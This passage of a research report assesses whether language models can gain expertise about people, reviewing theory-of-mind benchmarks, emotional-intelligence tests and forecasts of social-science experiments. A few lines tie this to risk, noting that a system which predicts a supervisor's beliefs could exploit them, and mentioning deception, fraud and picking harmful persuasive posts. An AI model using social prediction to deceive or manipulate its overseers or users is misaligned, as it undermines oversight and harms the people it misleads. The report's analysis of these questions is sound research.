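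Collins and Thorne themselves mention the second possibility, that a much-discussed puzzle can "overshadow" the details of a new one. For example, GPT-4o gave a 50% chance of survival to a cat that was already dead when it went into the box, because the question resembled Schrödinger's thought experiment. They accept that this could also describe the apocalypse answers. If so, the failure comes from too much writing about Monty Hall and tells us little about what models miss by not hearing people talk.

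Collins and Thorne predict that models will solve the apocalypse puzzle within a year or two, because people will have discussed the paper or developers will have intervened. Running the same prompt again cannot refute them, because success would fit this prediction and continued failure would fit their view of models. A better test would use models whose training data ended before the puzzle became public. If a larger model succeeded where a smaller one trained on the same text had failed, a change in human writing could not explain the difference. Researchers could also keep a set of new puzzles offline and give them to people and to each generation of models. Steady improvement by models on puzzles that nobody had discussed would count strongly against Collins and Thorne's explanation.

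Collins and Thorne accept that better design, scale and training improve models, and say they are explaining only one class of apparent improvements. But their conclusion that models fail as soon as they meet new kinds of questions is too strong. Chuma and colleagues report that AlphaProof Nexus, in which language models write proofs and a program checks them, solved 9 of 353 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Collins and Thorne could reply that machines should do well in fields with completely settled methods. Predicting people is not such a field, so forecasts of unpublished behavioural experiments, discussed later in this report, are a fairer test of their view.

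### Knowledge of time and place

Some knowledge is missing from training text even though people could easily put it into words. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners lack this kind of knowledge. He described the value of knowing "the particular circumstances of time and place", using the example of a shipper who makes a living by filling half-empty steamers. The shipper could easily say that the ship leaving on Tuesday has space, but a planning office does not have this information because thousands of people each hold a small piece of such knowledge, and most of it is soon out of date.

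Someone trying to influence an official needs the same sort of information, such as whether she quarrelled with her deputy this morning, and pretraining can't provide it. But Hayek's objection is about access to information, so it applies equally to a brilliant psychologist who has just arrived in town. An AI agent that could read the official's calendar and messages might know more about her week than most of her colleagues do.

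In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott uses the Greek word *mētis* for practical know-how that people develop in a particular place. For example, a captain who has crossed an ocean hands the ship to a local pilot to enter the harbour. He argues that official plans depend on such know-how without recording it, and his best evidence is the work-to-rule strike. When workers follow every regulation exactly, work slows drastically, so on normal days they must be doing something that the regulations do not describe.

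Written rules can leave a lot of room for judgment, as food-safety inspection shows. Spangher and colleagues cite research in which inspectors who applied the same code to identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time. Having inspectors review one another's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not. A model that had memorized the code could not have predicted from it what a particular inspector would decide.

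Some *mētis* can be written down. Scott recounts the Native American advice to plant maize when the oak leaves are the size of a squirrel's ear, a one-sentence rule whose planting date varies with when spring reaches each valley. Workers also write about their jobs, and staff forums contain many complaints about rules that nobody follows. These posts probably help a model most with large employers and common jobs, and are unlikely to cover the four people who run a particular licensing office.

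### Whether anyone can model social life

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith make the most sweeping argument. They reason that a computer can only run mathematical models, and that no adequate mathematical model of a human mind or a society is possible. Both, they say, are complex systems that keep changing, never return to an earlier state and produce new kinds of behaviour, so no sample of past behaviour, however large, is representative of future behaviour. They apply this to conversation too, because any remark can change what a conversation is about.

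Landgrebe and Smith's premise about complex systems is plausible, but expertise about people does not require a model that is adequate in their sense. Forecasters cannot predict the weather a month ahead, but their forecasts for tomorrow are still useful. Similarly, a fraudster doesn't need a theory of society, only a story that works on enough of the people who hear it. Landgrebe and Smith might answer that human skill does not consist of mathematical models, and that people can therefore cope with novelty where machines cannot.

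The evidence so far does not favour Landgrebe and Smith's 2019 claim that computers cannot pass the Turing test, in which a judge talks to a person and a machine by text and tries to tell which is which. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a persona. The conversations lasted only five minutes, so Landgrebe and Smith could still be right about longer ones. A weaker version of their claim, that a model's predictions get worse as circumstances move away from those in its training data, also deserves testing. Human experts' predictions also get worse in unfamiliar circumstances, so a useful test would compare how quickly each declines.

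### Three ways knowledge can be missing from text

The critics describe different obstacles, and what would overcome them depends on whether the missing knowledge is not yet written down, written but private, or impossible to write down. Collins's 2001 study of sapphire contains an example of each.

Physicists wanted sapphire mirrors for gravitational wave detectors because a sapphire crystal, once struck, rings for a very long time. The standard measure of this is called Q. A group in Moscow had claimed for about 20 years that sapphire had a Q of up to 400 million, but nobody elsewhere had got above about 50 million. The hard part was hanging the crystal from a thread without losing energy to the thread. Physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and one of the Russians then spent a week in Glasgow, but the Glasgow group did not succeed until he returned in June 1999.

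Much of what the Russian knew about hanging crystals was unwritten. Collins points out that an expert may not have noticed that a step matters. Such knowledge can be written down once someone asks the right question or the science advances. A model could also pick it up from recordings of people at work, such as the chats of experienced customer-support agents, which a later section discusses.

Other knowledge was written down but private. The Russian had left a crystal in Glasgow, and the physicists there spent three weeks trying 20 ways of hanging it without getting a high reading. When they told him, he checked the laboratory notebooks in Moscow and found that this crystal was not as good as he had said. Minutes, personnel files and internal messages are also written but private, and an AI system would need only access to them to learn what they contain.

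The Glasgow physicists had not yet seen a single high measurement, but they had no doubt that the Russian results were genuine. When Collins pressed their leader to explain, he described how the Russian's small adjustments kept improving the apparatus, but mostly he said that after working with someone for a week "you either trust them or you don't". That judgement may rest on knowledge that cannot be written down. Collins does not claim to have proved that any knowledge can never be put into words, and a person's inability to explain a judgement in an interview is weak evidence that it can't be explained.

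A model may be able to learn a rule from examples even when nobody can state it, as with much of grammar. Models have the most difficulty when people cannot state what they know and their behaviour leaves no record. A group's current sense of what is acceptable comes close to this, because it shifts as members deal with each other and any record shows how things stood earlier. A model trained on an office's messages up to March could learn that everyone joked about the merger. It would not know that people stopped joking about it in June, after the first redundancies, and never discussed the change.

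## Written tests of theory of mind and social understanding

Researchers gave language models the tests psychologists use to assess whether children understand other people's beliefs. Scores rose quickly, but researchers still disagree about whether the tests measure the same ability in a model as in a child.

### The tests

The best-known false-belief task has the same plot as the story of Nadia's keys. Sally puts a toy on the bed and leaves the room, and Anne hides it under the bed. The child taking the test has to say where Sally will look first when she comes back. Children too young to pass say she will look under the bed, as if Sally knew what they know.

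The OLMo 2 results showed that the test also needs a control story in which Sally stays and watches. In another common version, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and the test-taker has to say what that person thinks is inside.

Second-order questions are about beliefs about beliefs. Suppose Sally peeps through the keyhole and sees Anne hide the toy, without Anne noticing. Sally now knows where the toy is, but Anne thinks that Sally thinks it is on the bed.

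Other tests are about what people mean and feel. In a faux pas story, a visitor might call the curtains hideous without knowing that her host chose them last week. The test-taker has to see that the remark was hurtful but unintentionally so. In irony items, the test-taker has to recognise that someone who says "lovely weather" in a storm means the opposite, and in hinting items, that a remark about the cold may be a request to close the window. In the psychologist Francesca Happé's "strange stories", published in 1994, people lie, bluff and misunderstand each other, and the test-taker has to explain why.

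### The dispute of 2023 and 2024

In February 2023 Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, posted a paper suggesting that theory of mind might have emerged in language models as a by-product of learning language. The best model he tested, a version of GPT-3.5, solved more than 90% of his false-belief tasks.

Tomer Ullman replied within weeks by altering the tasks slightly so that the character no longer had a false belief. In one version the popcorn bag is transparent, so she can see what is in it. In others she cannot read the label, or she filled the bag herself. Keller and Eisenmann report that GPT-3.5 passed many of the original stories but failed the altered ones. Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a good average score. Anyone who understands why the label misleads her should also understand that it won't if she can see through the bag.

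Kosinski's 2024 version was much stricter. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks. Each consisted of eight stories, including controls in which the character's belief was true, and a model had to get all eight right to pass. The GPT-3.5 model that had done well on the first set solved 20% of the new tasks. The newer GPT-4 solved 75%, which Kosinski compared to the performance of six-year-olds.

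James Strachan, Cristina Becchio and colleagues then gave a wider range of tests to GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 and 1,907 people. The tests covered false belief, irony, hinting, faux pas and strange stories. According to IEEE Spectrum, GPT-4 matched people on false belief and beat them on every other test except faux pas. Llama 2 also matched people on false belief, but beat them on faux pas and did worse on the other three.

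Follow-up tests suggested that GPT-4's and Llama 2's scores on the faux pas test were both misleading. GPT-4 could work out the right answer but avoided committing to it, which the researchers attributed to OpenAI's efforts to keep it factual. Llama 2 probably scored high because the right answer to whether the speaker knew the remark was insulting was always "no".

Natalie Shapira, who had criticised Kosinski's work, objected that the models might have memorised the test questions and that paid participants do not always try hard. Keller and Eisenmann describe two studies that bear on memorisation. Chen and colleagues wrote tests from scratch, and GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people on all of them. Van Duijn and colleagues found that large models passed the original second-order Sally-Anne story but did not always pass reworded versions.

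Ullman's altered stories were open to interpretation too. Pi and colleagues examined the models' mistakes in 2025 and concluded that many came from failing to work out that people can see through a transparent bag. Many of the errors disappeared when the story stated this explicitly, which supports the view that the models could represent beliefs. The finding is less reassuring for anyone who wants to use a model to predict people, because descriptions of real situations rarely state who can see what.

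### Larger and harder tests

Trott and colleagues tested 41 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 192 short passages. In half of the passages, the character does not see the object being moved. Only the 14 models mentioned earlier (34%) showed even the basic ability to reliably shift their predictions according to what the character knew. The best models were right 74.5% of the time and the average was 56.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. The 613 people who each completed one passage were right about 83% of the time. Model accuracy rose by about eight points for every tenfold increase in parameters, while the amount of training text made no clear difference.

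Trott and colleagues also found that people use the word "thinks" as a cue, much as models do. Both were more likely to name the original hiding place after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the", and the effect was about as large in people as in the average model. But people responded far more strongly than models to what the character had seen. The largest models in the main sample had about 32 billion parameters, and the sample left out closed commercial models, which may well do better.

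*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on a much wider range of abilities. The benchmark has 46 kinds of task and more than 8,000 multiple-choice items in Chinese and English. Overall accuracy rose from 45–55% for the Llama 2 models of 2023 to over 80% for GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, both from late 2025.

Scores varied greatly by subject. On emotions, desires and non-literal language, most were between 80% and 95%. On perception, such as what someone standing elsewhere can see, the median was about 20%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the models were probably making the same mistake repeatedly, perhaps by describing their own view of the scene. Models also did much better on the kinds of task found in older benchmarks than on those Tong and colleagues introduced. They answered many of the older kinds correctly more than 90% of the time. The models had to answer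 with a single letter, without reasoning first, which may have lowered their scores.

To rule out memorisation, *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (Getachew and Saparov, 2025) tested models with StorySim, a program that generates random stories about people moving between places. GPT-4 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 100% on the Sally-Anne story, but on random stories of the same length, GPT-4 scored 75% and DeepSeek-R1 87%. Twelve students who answered StorySim questions averaged 96%.

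They also used stories of 100 events to compare two questions with the same answer. One took the form "Where does Bob think Charlie thinks Alice is?" The other asked where Alice went when Bob and Charlie were in the same room as her. Every model did much better on the second question, but that question also tells the model which event to look for, so part of the difference may come from the difficulty of searching a long story. On the first question, GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 were only nine points apart, although GPT-5.4 is about two years newer.

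The newest frontier models have taken a test designed to close another loophole. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a question can name several people without requiring anyone to keep their beliefs apart. Suppose Amy and Ben together watch someone put a cake in the cupboard. That one event settles both beliefs in the question "Where does Amy think Ben thinks the cake is?", even though it is worded as a second-order question. Now suppose they both see the cake go into the fridge, Ben leaves, and Amy sees someone move it to the cupboard. Amy's belief about where the cake is depends on the second event, but her belief about where Ben thinks it is depends on the first. The paper defines the effective order of a question as the number of different events needed to settle its successive beliefs, which is one in the first story and two in the second.

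By this measure, many questions that looked hard were easier than they seemed. In Hi-ToM, a benchmark with questions up to the fourth order, only 2.5% of the fourth-order questions required four separate events. In 85% of them, the right answer was also the answer to a shorter question or the object's actual location. Street and colleagues claimed that language models match adults on higher-order theory of mind, and You and colleagues also checked the test behind that claim. Its levels run from two to six, and none of the statements above level three was as deep as its wording suggested.

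You et al. then wrote 1,000 questions that required as many levels of reasoning about mental states as their wording implied. When answering directly, GPT-6 Sol was right on 92% of first-order questions and 32.5% of fourth-order ones, and Claude Opus 5.5 was right on 69.5% and 16%. Average accuracy across four frontier models fell from 73.5% to 20%. When the models could reason at length before answering, they averaged 60.5% on fourth-order questions.

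Few practical tasks require tracking fourth-order beliefs, but someone hiding her mistake from a colleague must track what he thinks she knows, which is a second-order belief. On second-order questions, the four models averaged 44.6% when they answered directly and 62% when prompted to reason step by step. In two open models that You and colleagues examined more closely, most wrong second-order answers gave Ben's actual belief instead of what Amy thought he believed.

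### Stating a belief and using it

A model may correctly identify what someone believes but fail to use this to predict or judge their behaviour. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions: whether Mary is likely to know about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and, once told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

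| Model | Does she know? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

These models almost always answered the first question correctly, but in many of their other answers they treated Mary as if she knew about the mould. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned step by step that the neighbour would worry about safety and call animal control.

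The judgement question is partly ambiguous, since buying mouldy chips can be called a bad choice even if Mary had no way of knowing about the mould. The question about what she will do doesn't have this ambiguity, and three human annotators agreed on the answers to every story. Storytelling conventions may explain some of the errors. Writers seldom mention a hidden snake unless somebody is going to find it, so a model trained on stories may predict that the neighbour will react to it.

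Reminding Claude 3.5 Sonnet of its own answer to the first question raised its score from 67% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgement. GPT-4o also improved with a reminder, but reached only 42.2% on judgement. So the models often had the information they needed but did not use it without a reminder. Gu and colleagues still found the gap in GPT-5, released in August 2025, but did not test any later models.

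Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, found a similar weakness in GPT-4o-mini. In one scenario, someone asks "Can you open the window?" when the handle is broken. This is a request if the speaker doesn't know about the handle, but if both people know, it is probably a real question about whether the window still opens. The model often chose actions for the listener that did not fit what the two people knew.

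Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, concluded that most theory-of-mind benchmarks are broken for language models. They argued that the benchmarks measure whether a model can predict what others will do (literal theory of mind) but not whether it adapts to them (functional theory of mind). We cannot assume a model will act on its prediction of someone's next move, as we usually can with a person. A 2026 survey, *Agentic Large Language Models*, calls this difference between predicting and acting the knowing-doing gap.

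Their main example is rock, paper, scissors. A model plays 100 rounds against an opponent that makes the same move every time, such as rock. A win scores +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. They measure the average regret per round,

regret = (1/T) · Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ),

where T is the number of rounds, rₜ is the model's score in round t and r*ₜ is the score of the best possible play. Always playing paper against rock has a regret of 0, and choosing at random has an expected regret of 1. The largest Llama 2 chat model predicted the opponent's move correctly 92% of the time, but its regret was 0.86, so it played little better than chance. If it had always played the winning reply to its own prediction, its regret would have been 0.12.

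This shows that a model can predict well and still play badly, but it doesn't mean the benchmarks are broken. The difference between 0.86 and 0.12 suggests that the model had nearly all the information it needed. A developer could close much of the gap by having the model predict first and then choose a reply, much as the reminder helped in SimpleToM. Some uses require only the prediction, such as when a model advises a person who then acts.

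The game is also a poor test of understanding minds. A simple program that learned from the opponent's past moves, with no concept of the opponent's beliefs, had a regret of 0.08, lower than any of the language models. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they define the ability by what an agent achieves, whatever method it uses. But that means a benchmark about beliefs measures something their game does not. The experiment also tested only early open models.

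Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, designed a game in which the best choice depends on what each player knows about the other. Two models each receive a profession and the same list of four words, and try to pick the same word without communicating. Each model also knows whether its own profession has been revealed to the other. Suppose one is a chef, the other is a surgeon, and the words are "recipe", "scalpel", "knife" and "time". If each knows the other's profession, both should choose "knife". If the chef knows that the other player is a surgeon but the surgeon knows nothing about the chef, both should choose "scalpel". If neither knows the other's profession, both should choose "time", which is unrelated to either profession.

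Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only frontier model of the 14 tested, made the expected choice almost every time in the first two situations. In the third, it did poorly unless the prompt told it to consider what the other player knew. Most other models succeeded only 20–30% of the time in the second situation, usually because the better-informed player didn't account for what the other didn't know. So at least one 2026 model can base its choices on what another player knows. But each model played against a copy of itself, and a copy is easier to predict than an unfamiliar player. Gemini 3.1 Pro had also written the scenarios.

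### Inside the models

Studies of models' internal workings help show how models reach correct answers. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes a procedure that two Llama models and a Qwen model use in false-belief stories. The model links each character to an object and its state, then looks back to retrieve the relevant state when asked about that character. If one character can see another, a further lookback updates what the first one believes. *Social reasoning in AI traced to an extremely small set of parameters* (Petrova, 2025) reports Wu and colleagues' finding that altering as little as 0.001% of a model's parameters greatly lowered its false-belief scores, while altering the same number at random had almost no effect. The targeted change also made models worse at finding information in a text, so these parameters are not only for reasoning about minds.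 Behavioural scores alone cannot show whether a model remembered an answer or worked it out, but the lookback study is good evidence that some answers are worked out. However, the study covers only short, simple stories, so it does not show that models use the same procedure in situations such as a salary negotiation.

### Emotional intelligence and workplace judgement

Language models do best on tests that ask for a sensible response to a social situation. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (2025), Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro evaluated six models, including ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on five standard tests of emotional intelligence. In one item, a colleague has taken credit for Michael's idea, and the best option is for him to talk to his superior. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people in the original validation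 studies.

The researchers then had ChatGPT-4 write new items for each test and gave the original and new versions to 467 people. Overall, the two versions were about equally difficult. This makes it less likely that the high scores came from simple memorisation, since writing a usable new item requires some understanding of why one response is better than another.

A situational judgement test describes a problem, often at work, and asks which responses would be most and least effective. Some employers use these tests to select staff. In *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (2024), Mittelstädt and colleagues gave such a test to five chatbots and compared their results with those of 276 people. Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and You.com's assistant did significantly better than the people, and the chatbots' ratings of the possible responses agreed well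 with experts' ratings.

These tests largely reward knowing what people ought to do. The right answer is usually the one recommended by experts or a psychological theory, and advice columns and management books contain many such recommendations. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart inferred from their study of games that post-training also shifts models' predictions towards how people ought to act. A model could therefore score higher than most people on what Michael should do and still be wrong about what he will do, which may be to say nothing and resent his colleague.

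### What a written test can show

A written test with new stories and matched controls can show that a model draws the right conclusions from information about who saw what, but not whether it has a theory of mind in the sense of an inner experience of other minds. Strachan told IEEE Spectrum that nobody even has an idea of how to test for that. In the same article, the linguist Emily Bender asks why it should matter whether a text system's answers resemble people's. The resemblance matters for risk because a system that correctly predicts what a supervisor will believe can exploit that prediction, regardless of how it reached it.

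Claims that a model has reached human level depend heavily on how people were tested. The students who tried StorySim averaged 96%, but people scored only 33% on You and colleagues' questions, which they had to answer without rereading the stories. On the fourth- and fifth-order questions, they scored about 9%, far below the models that could reason at length. Such a low score is probably a poor measure of how people cope in conversation. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) describes a theory that people have a fast, automatic form of theory of mind and a slow, effortful one that they use less often. Deeply nested written questions mostly test the slow one.

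A story also spares the test-taker from having to pick out the facts that matter, because its author has already chosen them. In an office, someone has to notice that the finance director missed the meeting where the figures changed, and realise what his absence means. A written answer also doesn't test planning theory of mind, the ability to find out what another person knows and wants and then act to change that person's mind.

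A test's answer key is also limited because it records what the test's author expects a character to do. A real Sally who knows that Anne likes to play tricks might look under the bed first. To find out whether a model would predict that, researchers have to compare its predictions with what real people did.

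## Forecasting how people will behave

Comparing a model's predictions with what people did in experiments means little if the results were in its training data. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024) gave three models the materials from 156 experiments in leading psychology and management journals, and the models reproduced 73–81% of the main effects. All of those results were already in print, so it is unclear how much of the success was recall. Lehr and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT could simulate known results but had little success in predicting highly novel data.

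A model cannot recall results that first appeared after its training data ended, but it may have read about similar experiments. If fifty studies have found that reminder letters slightly increase tax payments, anyone who has read them will expect the same of the fifty-first. Human experts also forecast from past studies, so doing this counts as knowledge about people, but it may fail when researchers try something new.

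### Survey experiments

For *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (2026), Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues assembled an archive of 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants. A typical survey experiment shows a message to some participants but not to others, then asks everyone the same questions. The difference between the groups' average answers is the treatment effect, and the archive contained 469 such effects.

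The researchers described hypothetical Americans to GPT-4, showed it the experimental materials and had it estimate how each person would answer. They calculated the predicted effects from these estimates instead of asking GPT-4 for the effects directly. For example, if the simulated people who read a message about vaccines rate their willingness to get vaccinated at 62 out of 100 on average, and those who did not read it average 58, the predicted effect is 4 points.

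GPT-4's predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 for a nearly identical archive and 0.90 for the unpublished studies in it. The 2026 version also reports high correlations for studies that were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended, a pattern that recall of published results would not produce.

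A correlation shows whether forecasts rise and fall with the real effects, but not whether they are the right size. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is 1, even though every forecast is double the real effect. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary on the study that GPT-4's predicted effects were also about twice as big as the real ones. A campaign could use such forecasts to choose between two messages, but they would be a poor guide to whether the better one is worth paying for.

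GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, which is a demanding standard because averaging many people's guesses cancels out many of their individual mistakes. Bickley found that combining the human and model forecasts worked better than using either alone, so people and the model made partly different errors. Ashokkumar and colleagues also examined 15 megastudies, which each test many interventions at once. The correlations were lower there, but still comparable to those of pooled experts.

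*Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) found a similar match between forecasts and results in a single large experiment on emotions, gender and social perception. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the real effects, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for those of the older GPT-3.5.

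Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to make people less willing to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley points out that a model could refuse to write such posts and still help someone pick the most harmful ones from an existing set.

### Treatment effects in economics

People's survey answers are often easier to predict than their behavior. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) tested newer models on a broader set of experiments, including studies of tutoring software, job search, HIV treatment and property tax appeals.

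Economists often register an experiment before they see its results by filing a document that describes the participants, the treatment and the outcomes. Vivalt looked for registered studies whose results first became public in 2026. Claude Opus 5 wrote forecasting questions from the registered plans and GPT-6 Astra reviewed them, and neither had access to the finished papers. One question was how many percentage points a group of pricing treatments would add to a visitor's chance of buying something from a shop. The forecasting models read the plans and questions and, without web search or other tools, gave a best estimate and a range for each effect.

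Each model forecast only results released after its reported training cutoff. GPT-6 Astra's cutoff was 30 April 2026, so Vivalt tested it on 862 questions from 21 papers released from May onwards. She dropped a paper if any of its findings had come out earlier, even in a seminar abstract or a news story. She also asked the models to report any results they remembered, and they recognised some from the papers she had excluded but none from those she kept.

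To compare outcomes as different as exam marks and purchases, Vivalt expressed effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much an outcome varies between people. If exam marks have a standard deviation of 10 points, a tutoring programme that raises them by 1 point has an effect of 0.1 standard deviations.

Suppose three programmes have real effects of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40, and a model predicts 0.08, 0.05 and 0.20. The table compares the model's errors with those of two simple rules.

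| Forecast | Errors | Median error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's | 0.03, 0.05, 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.014 |
| Always zero | 0.05, 0.10, 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.058 |
| Mean of the other two programmes | 0.20, 0.125, 0.325 | 0.20 | 0.054 |

The median error is the middle one, so a single large error hardly affects it. The mean squared error squares each error before averaging, which gives large errors much more weight. The error of 0.20 accounts for more than 90% of the model's mean squared error.

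Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations. Its mean squared error was 0.021, about 40% below the 0.035 from predicting the other papers' mean. Predicting zero gave 0.040. These comparisons are necessary because many effects in the sample were small, so always predicting no effect would often be nearly right.

Some of the remaining error was unavoidable, because an experiment with a limited number of participants measures its effect imprecisely. Vivalt could subtract this sampling error for 19 of the 21 papers. After that correction, Astra's mean squared error was 0.015, less than half the 0.032 for the other papers' mean.

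The models also estimated their own uncertainty reasonably well. Their ranges were meant to contain the reported effect 80% of the time, and five of the six models' ranges did so between 75% and 83% of the time. Errors were generally larger when the ranges were wider, so a range's width could indicate how hard a result was to predict.

Vivalt did not have people forecast the same questions, so we cannot tell from her study whether Astra is better than an economist. As the closest substitute, she took a set of older development studies and predicted each study's effect from others that had tested the same intervention on the same outcome, with a median error of 0.093. But those studies had larger effects than the new sample, and once she rescaled them to match, Astra's advantage in squared error was no longer statistically significant.

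The registered plans probably helped the models a good deal, because researchers choose treatments they expect to work and their plans often make clear what they expect. Forecasts also tended to be better for studies with longer plans. The plans for three of the 21 papers included findings from a pilot study, and those three papers supplied 611 of the 862 questions. Vivalt gave every paper equal weight in the mean squared error, so leaving out the three changed it little, to 0.023 for Astra and 0.038 for the other papers' mean. Her results therefore show what a model can forecast once an expert has picked out the relevant facts, as the person who sets a written test also does.

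Even GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September 2024, beat both simple rules on results released in 2026. Collins and Thorne suggest that models improve because people have written about the problem, but that cannot explain correct forecasts of results nobody had published. On the 21 papers used to test Astra, GPT-5.1 had a mean squared error of 0.030, and the five newer models all scored between 0.021 and 0.024. The improvement since GPT-5.1 is clear, but the newer models perform similarly to one another, and 21 papers are too few to establish a trend.

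### Realistic answers and wrong effects

Vivalt asked for effects directly. Many researchers instead build simulated respondents and check whether their answers resemble those of real people. Li and Ji (2026) argue in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects in social science experiments* that such a resemblance is weak evidence that the simulation will predict treatment effects accurately.

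Suppose support for a policy averages 58 out of 100 among people who didn't see a message and 62 among people who did. A model that predicts 60 for both groups is off by only two points for each group. But it predicts that the message had no effect, when it raised support by four points.

Li and Ji tested this with a climate experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw one of 11 interventions or none. Three small models received each participant's profile and predicted their answers on a 100-point scale. Their predictions were off by 24 to 26 points on average, slightly worse than two standard regression methods, which were off by 23 to 24. The models' estimates of treatment effects were off by about 9 points, compared with about 4 for the regressions. The regressions had an advantage because they were fitted to human data.

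Other results in the study do not depend on that comparison. Countries with the most realistic simulated answers did not generally have the most accurate predicted effects, and the correlation between the two kinds of error was only 0.10. When Li and Ji gave the models the answers of similar real people as examples, the simulated answers became more realistic, but the predicted effects became less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome.

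The errors were largest for behaviour, which the experiment measured with a task that let participants earn up to eight planted trees. The correlation between belief in climate change and the number of trees earned was only 0.11 among real people. It was 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's simulated answers, and rose to 0.75 when the prompt told the model to reason from a person's values to their actions. The model relied too much on people's beliefs to predict their behaviour. Ordinary text may encourage this mistake, since people write more readily about their convictions than about failing to act on them.

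Ashokkumar and colleagues and Vivalt compared predicted effects with real ones, so Li and Ji's objection doesn't undermine their figures. Li and Ji also used small, fairly old models, and all their interventions concerned climate change. Many of the outcomes in Vivalt's study were actions, and the newer models still forecast them with some success. Li and Ji's study is evidence against treating a lifelike simulation as proof of expertise.

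### Models trained on records of behaviour

Some researchers have improved predictions by training a model further on data from experiments. Binz and colleagues (2025) found that Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, predicted people better than its base model. Its extra training data, Psych-101, contains more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments. The data record each participant's choices in order, so Centaur can use a person's earlier choices in a task to predict later ones.

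In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) built SocSci210, a similar collection for the social sciences. It contains 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments, along with participant details such as age, race and income. The researchers trained small models on 170 of the experiments and tested them on the other 40.

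They used two measures. One is how far the predicted answers would have to move, on average, along the scale (from 0 to 1) for their distribution to match that of the real answers. The other is accuracy for individual participants, with partial credit for near misses.

| Forecaster | Distance from real distribution | Individual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B before the extra training | 0.205 | 72.9% |
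| Qwen2.5-14B after it | 0.151 | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.174 | 72.9% |
| Guessing evenly across the scale | 0.203 | 61.2% |

Before the extra training, Qwen's distribution of answers was no closer to the real one than an even guess. Afterwards it was closer than GPT-4o's, but individual accuracy had fallen. A model can lose individual accuracy just by matching the distribution better. Suppose a third of people answer 3, a third answer 4 and a third answer 5. A model that always predicts 4 is wrong by 0.67 on average. A model that predicts each answer a third of the time, but cannot tell who will give which, matches the distribution exactly but is wrong by 0.89 on average. A different training method, which contrasted the answers of different participants, raised individual accuracy to 74.0% but improved the match to the real distribution much less.

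This success is not evidence about what models can learn from text alone, because the extra training data came from laboratories and surveys, where researchers put people in controlled situations and recorded every response. People do not normally write down such information for one another. The improvement shows that a language model is a good starting point for learning from these records, and that the original model either lacked some of the information in them or did not use it. Kolluri and colleagues started from models that had already gone through post-training, which tends to make models worse at predicting people, so the extra training may have partly restored an ability the models had gained in pretraining.

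Even a small amount of human data can help a model forecast behavior. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) gave GPT-4o instructions that described different depths of strategic reasoning and did not change its parameters. They chose the mixture of instructions that best matched people's choices in a few related games. In one of these, each player asks for an amount between 11 and 20 and earns a bonus for asking for exactly one less than the opponent.

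Manning and Horton then designed 883,320 new games and had 4,500 people play a random sample of 1,500. The vast majority of these games cannot have been in any model's training data. On average, GPT-4o with the chosen instructions assigned 1.54 times as much probability to people's actual choices as GPT-4o without them, and 1.38 times as much as an equilibrium from game theory, which assumes that each player responds perfectly to the others. GPT-4o without the instructions therefore seems to have done no better than the equilibrium in unfamiliar games, despite how much people have written about how they compete and cooperate.

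### Cultures with little text

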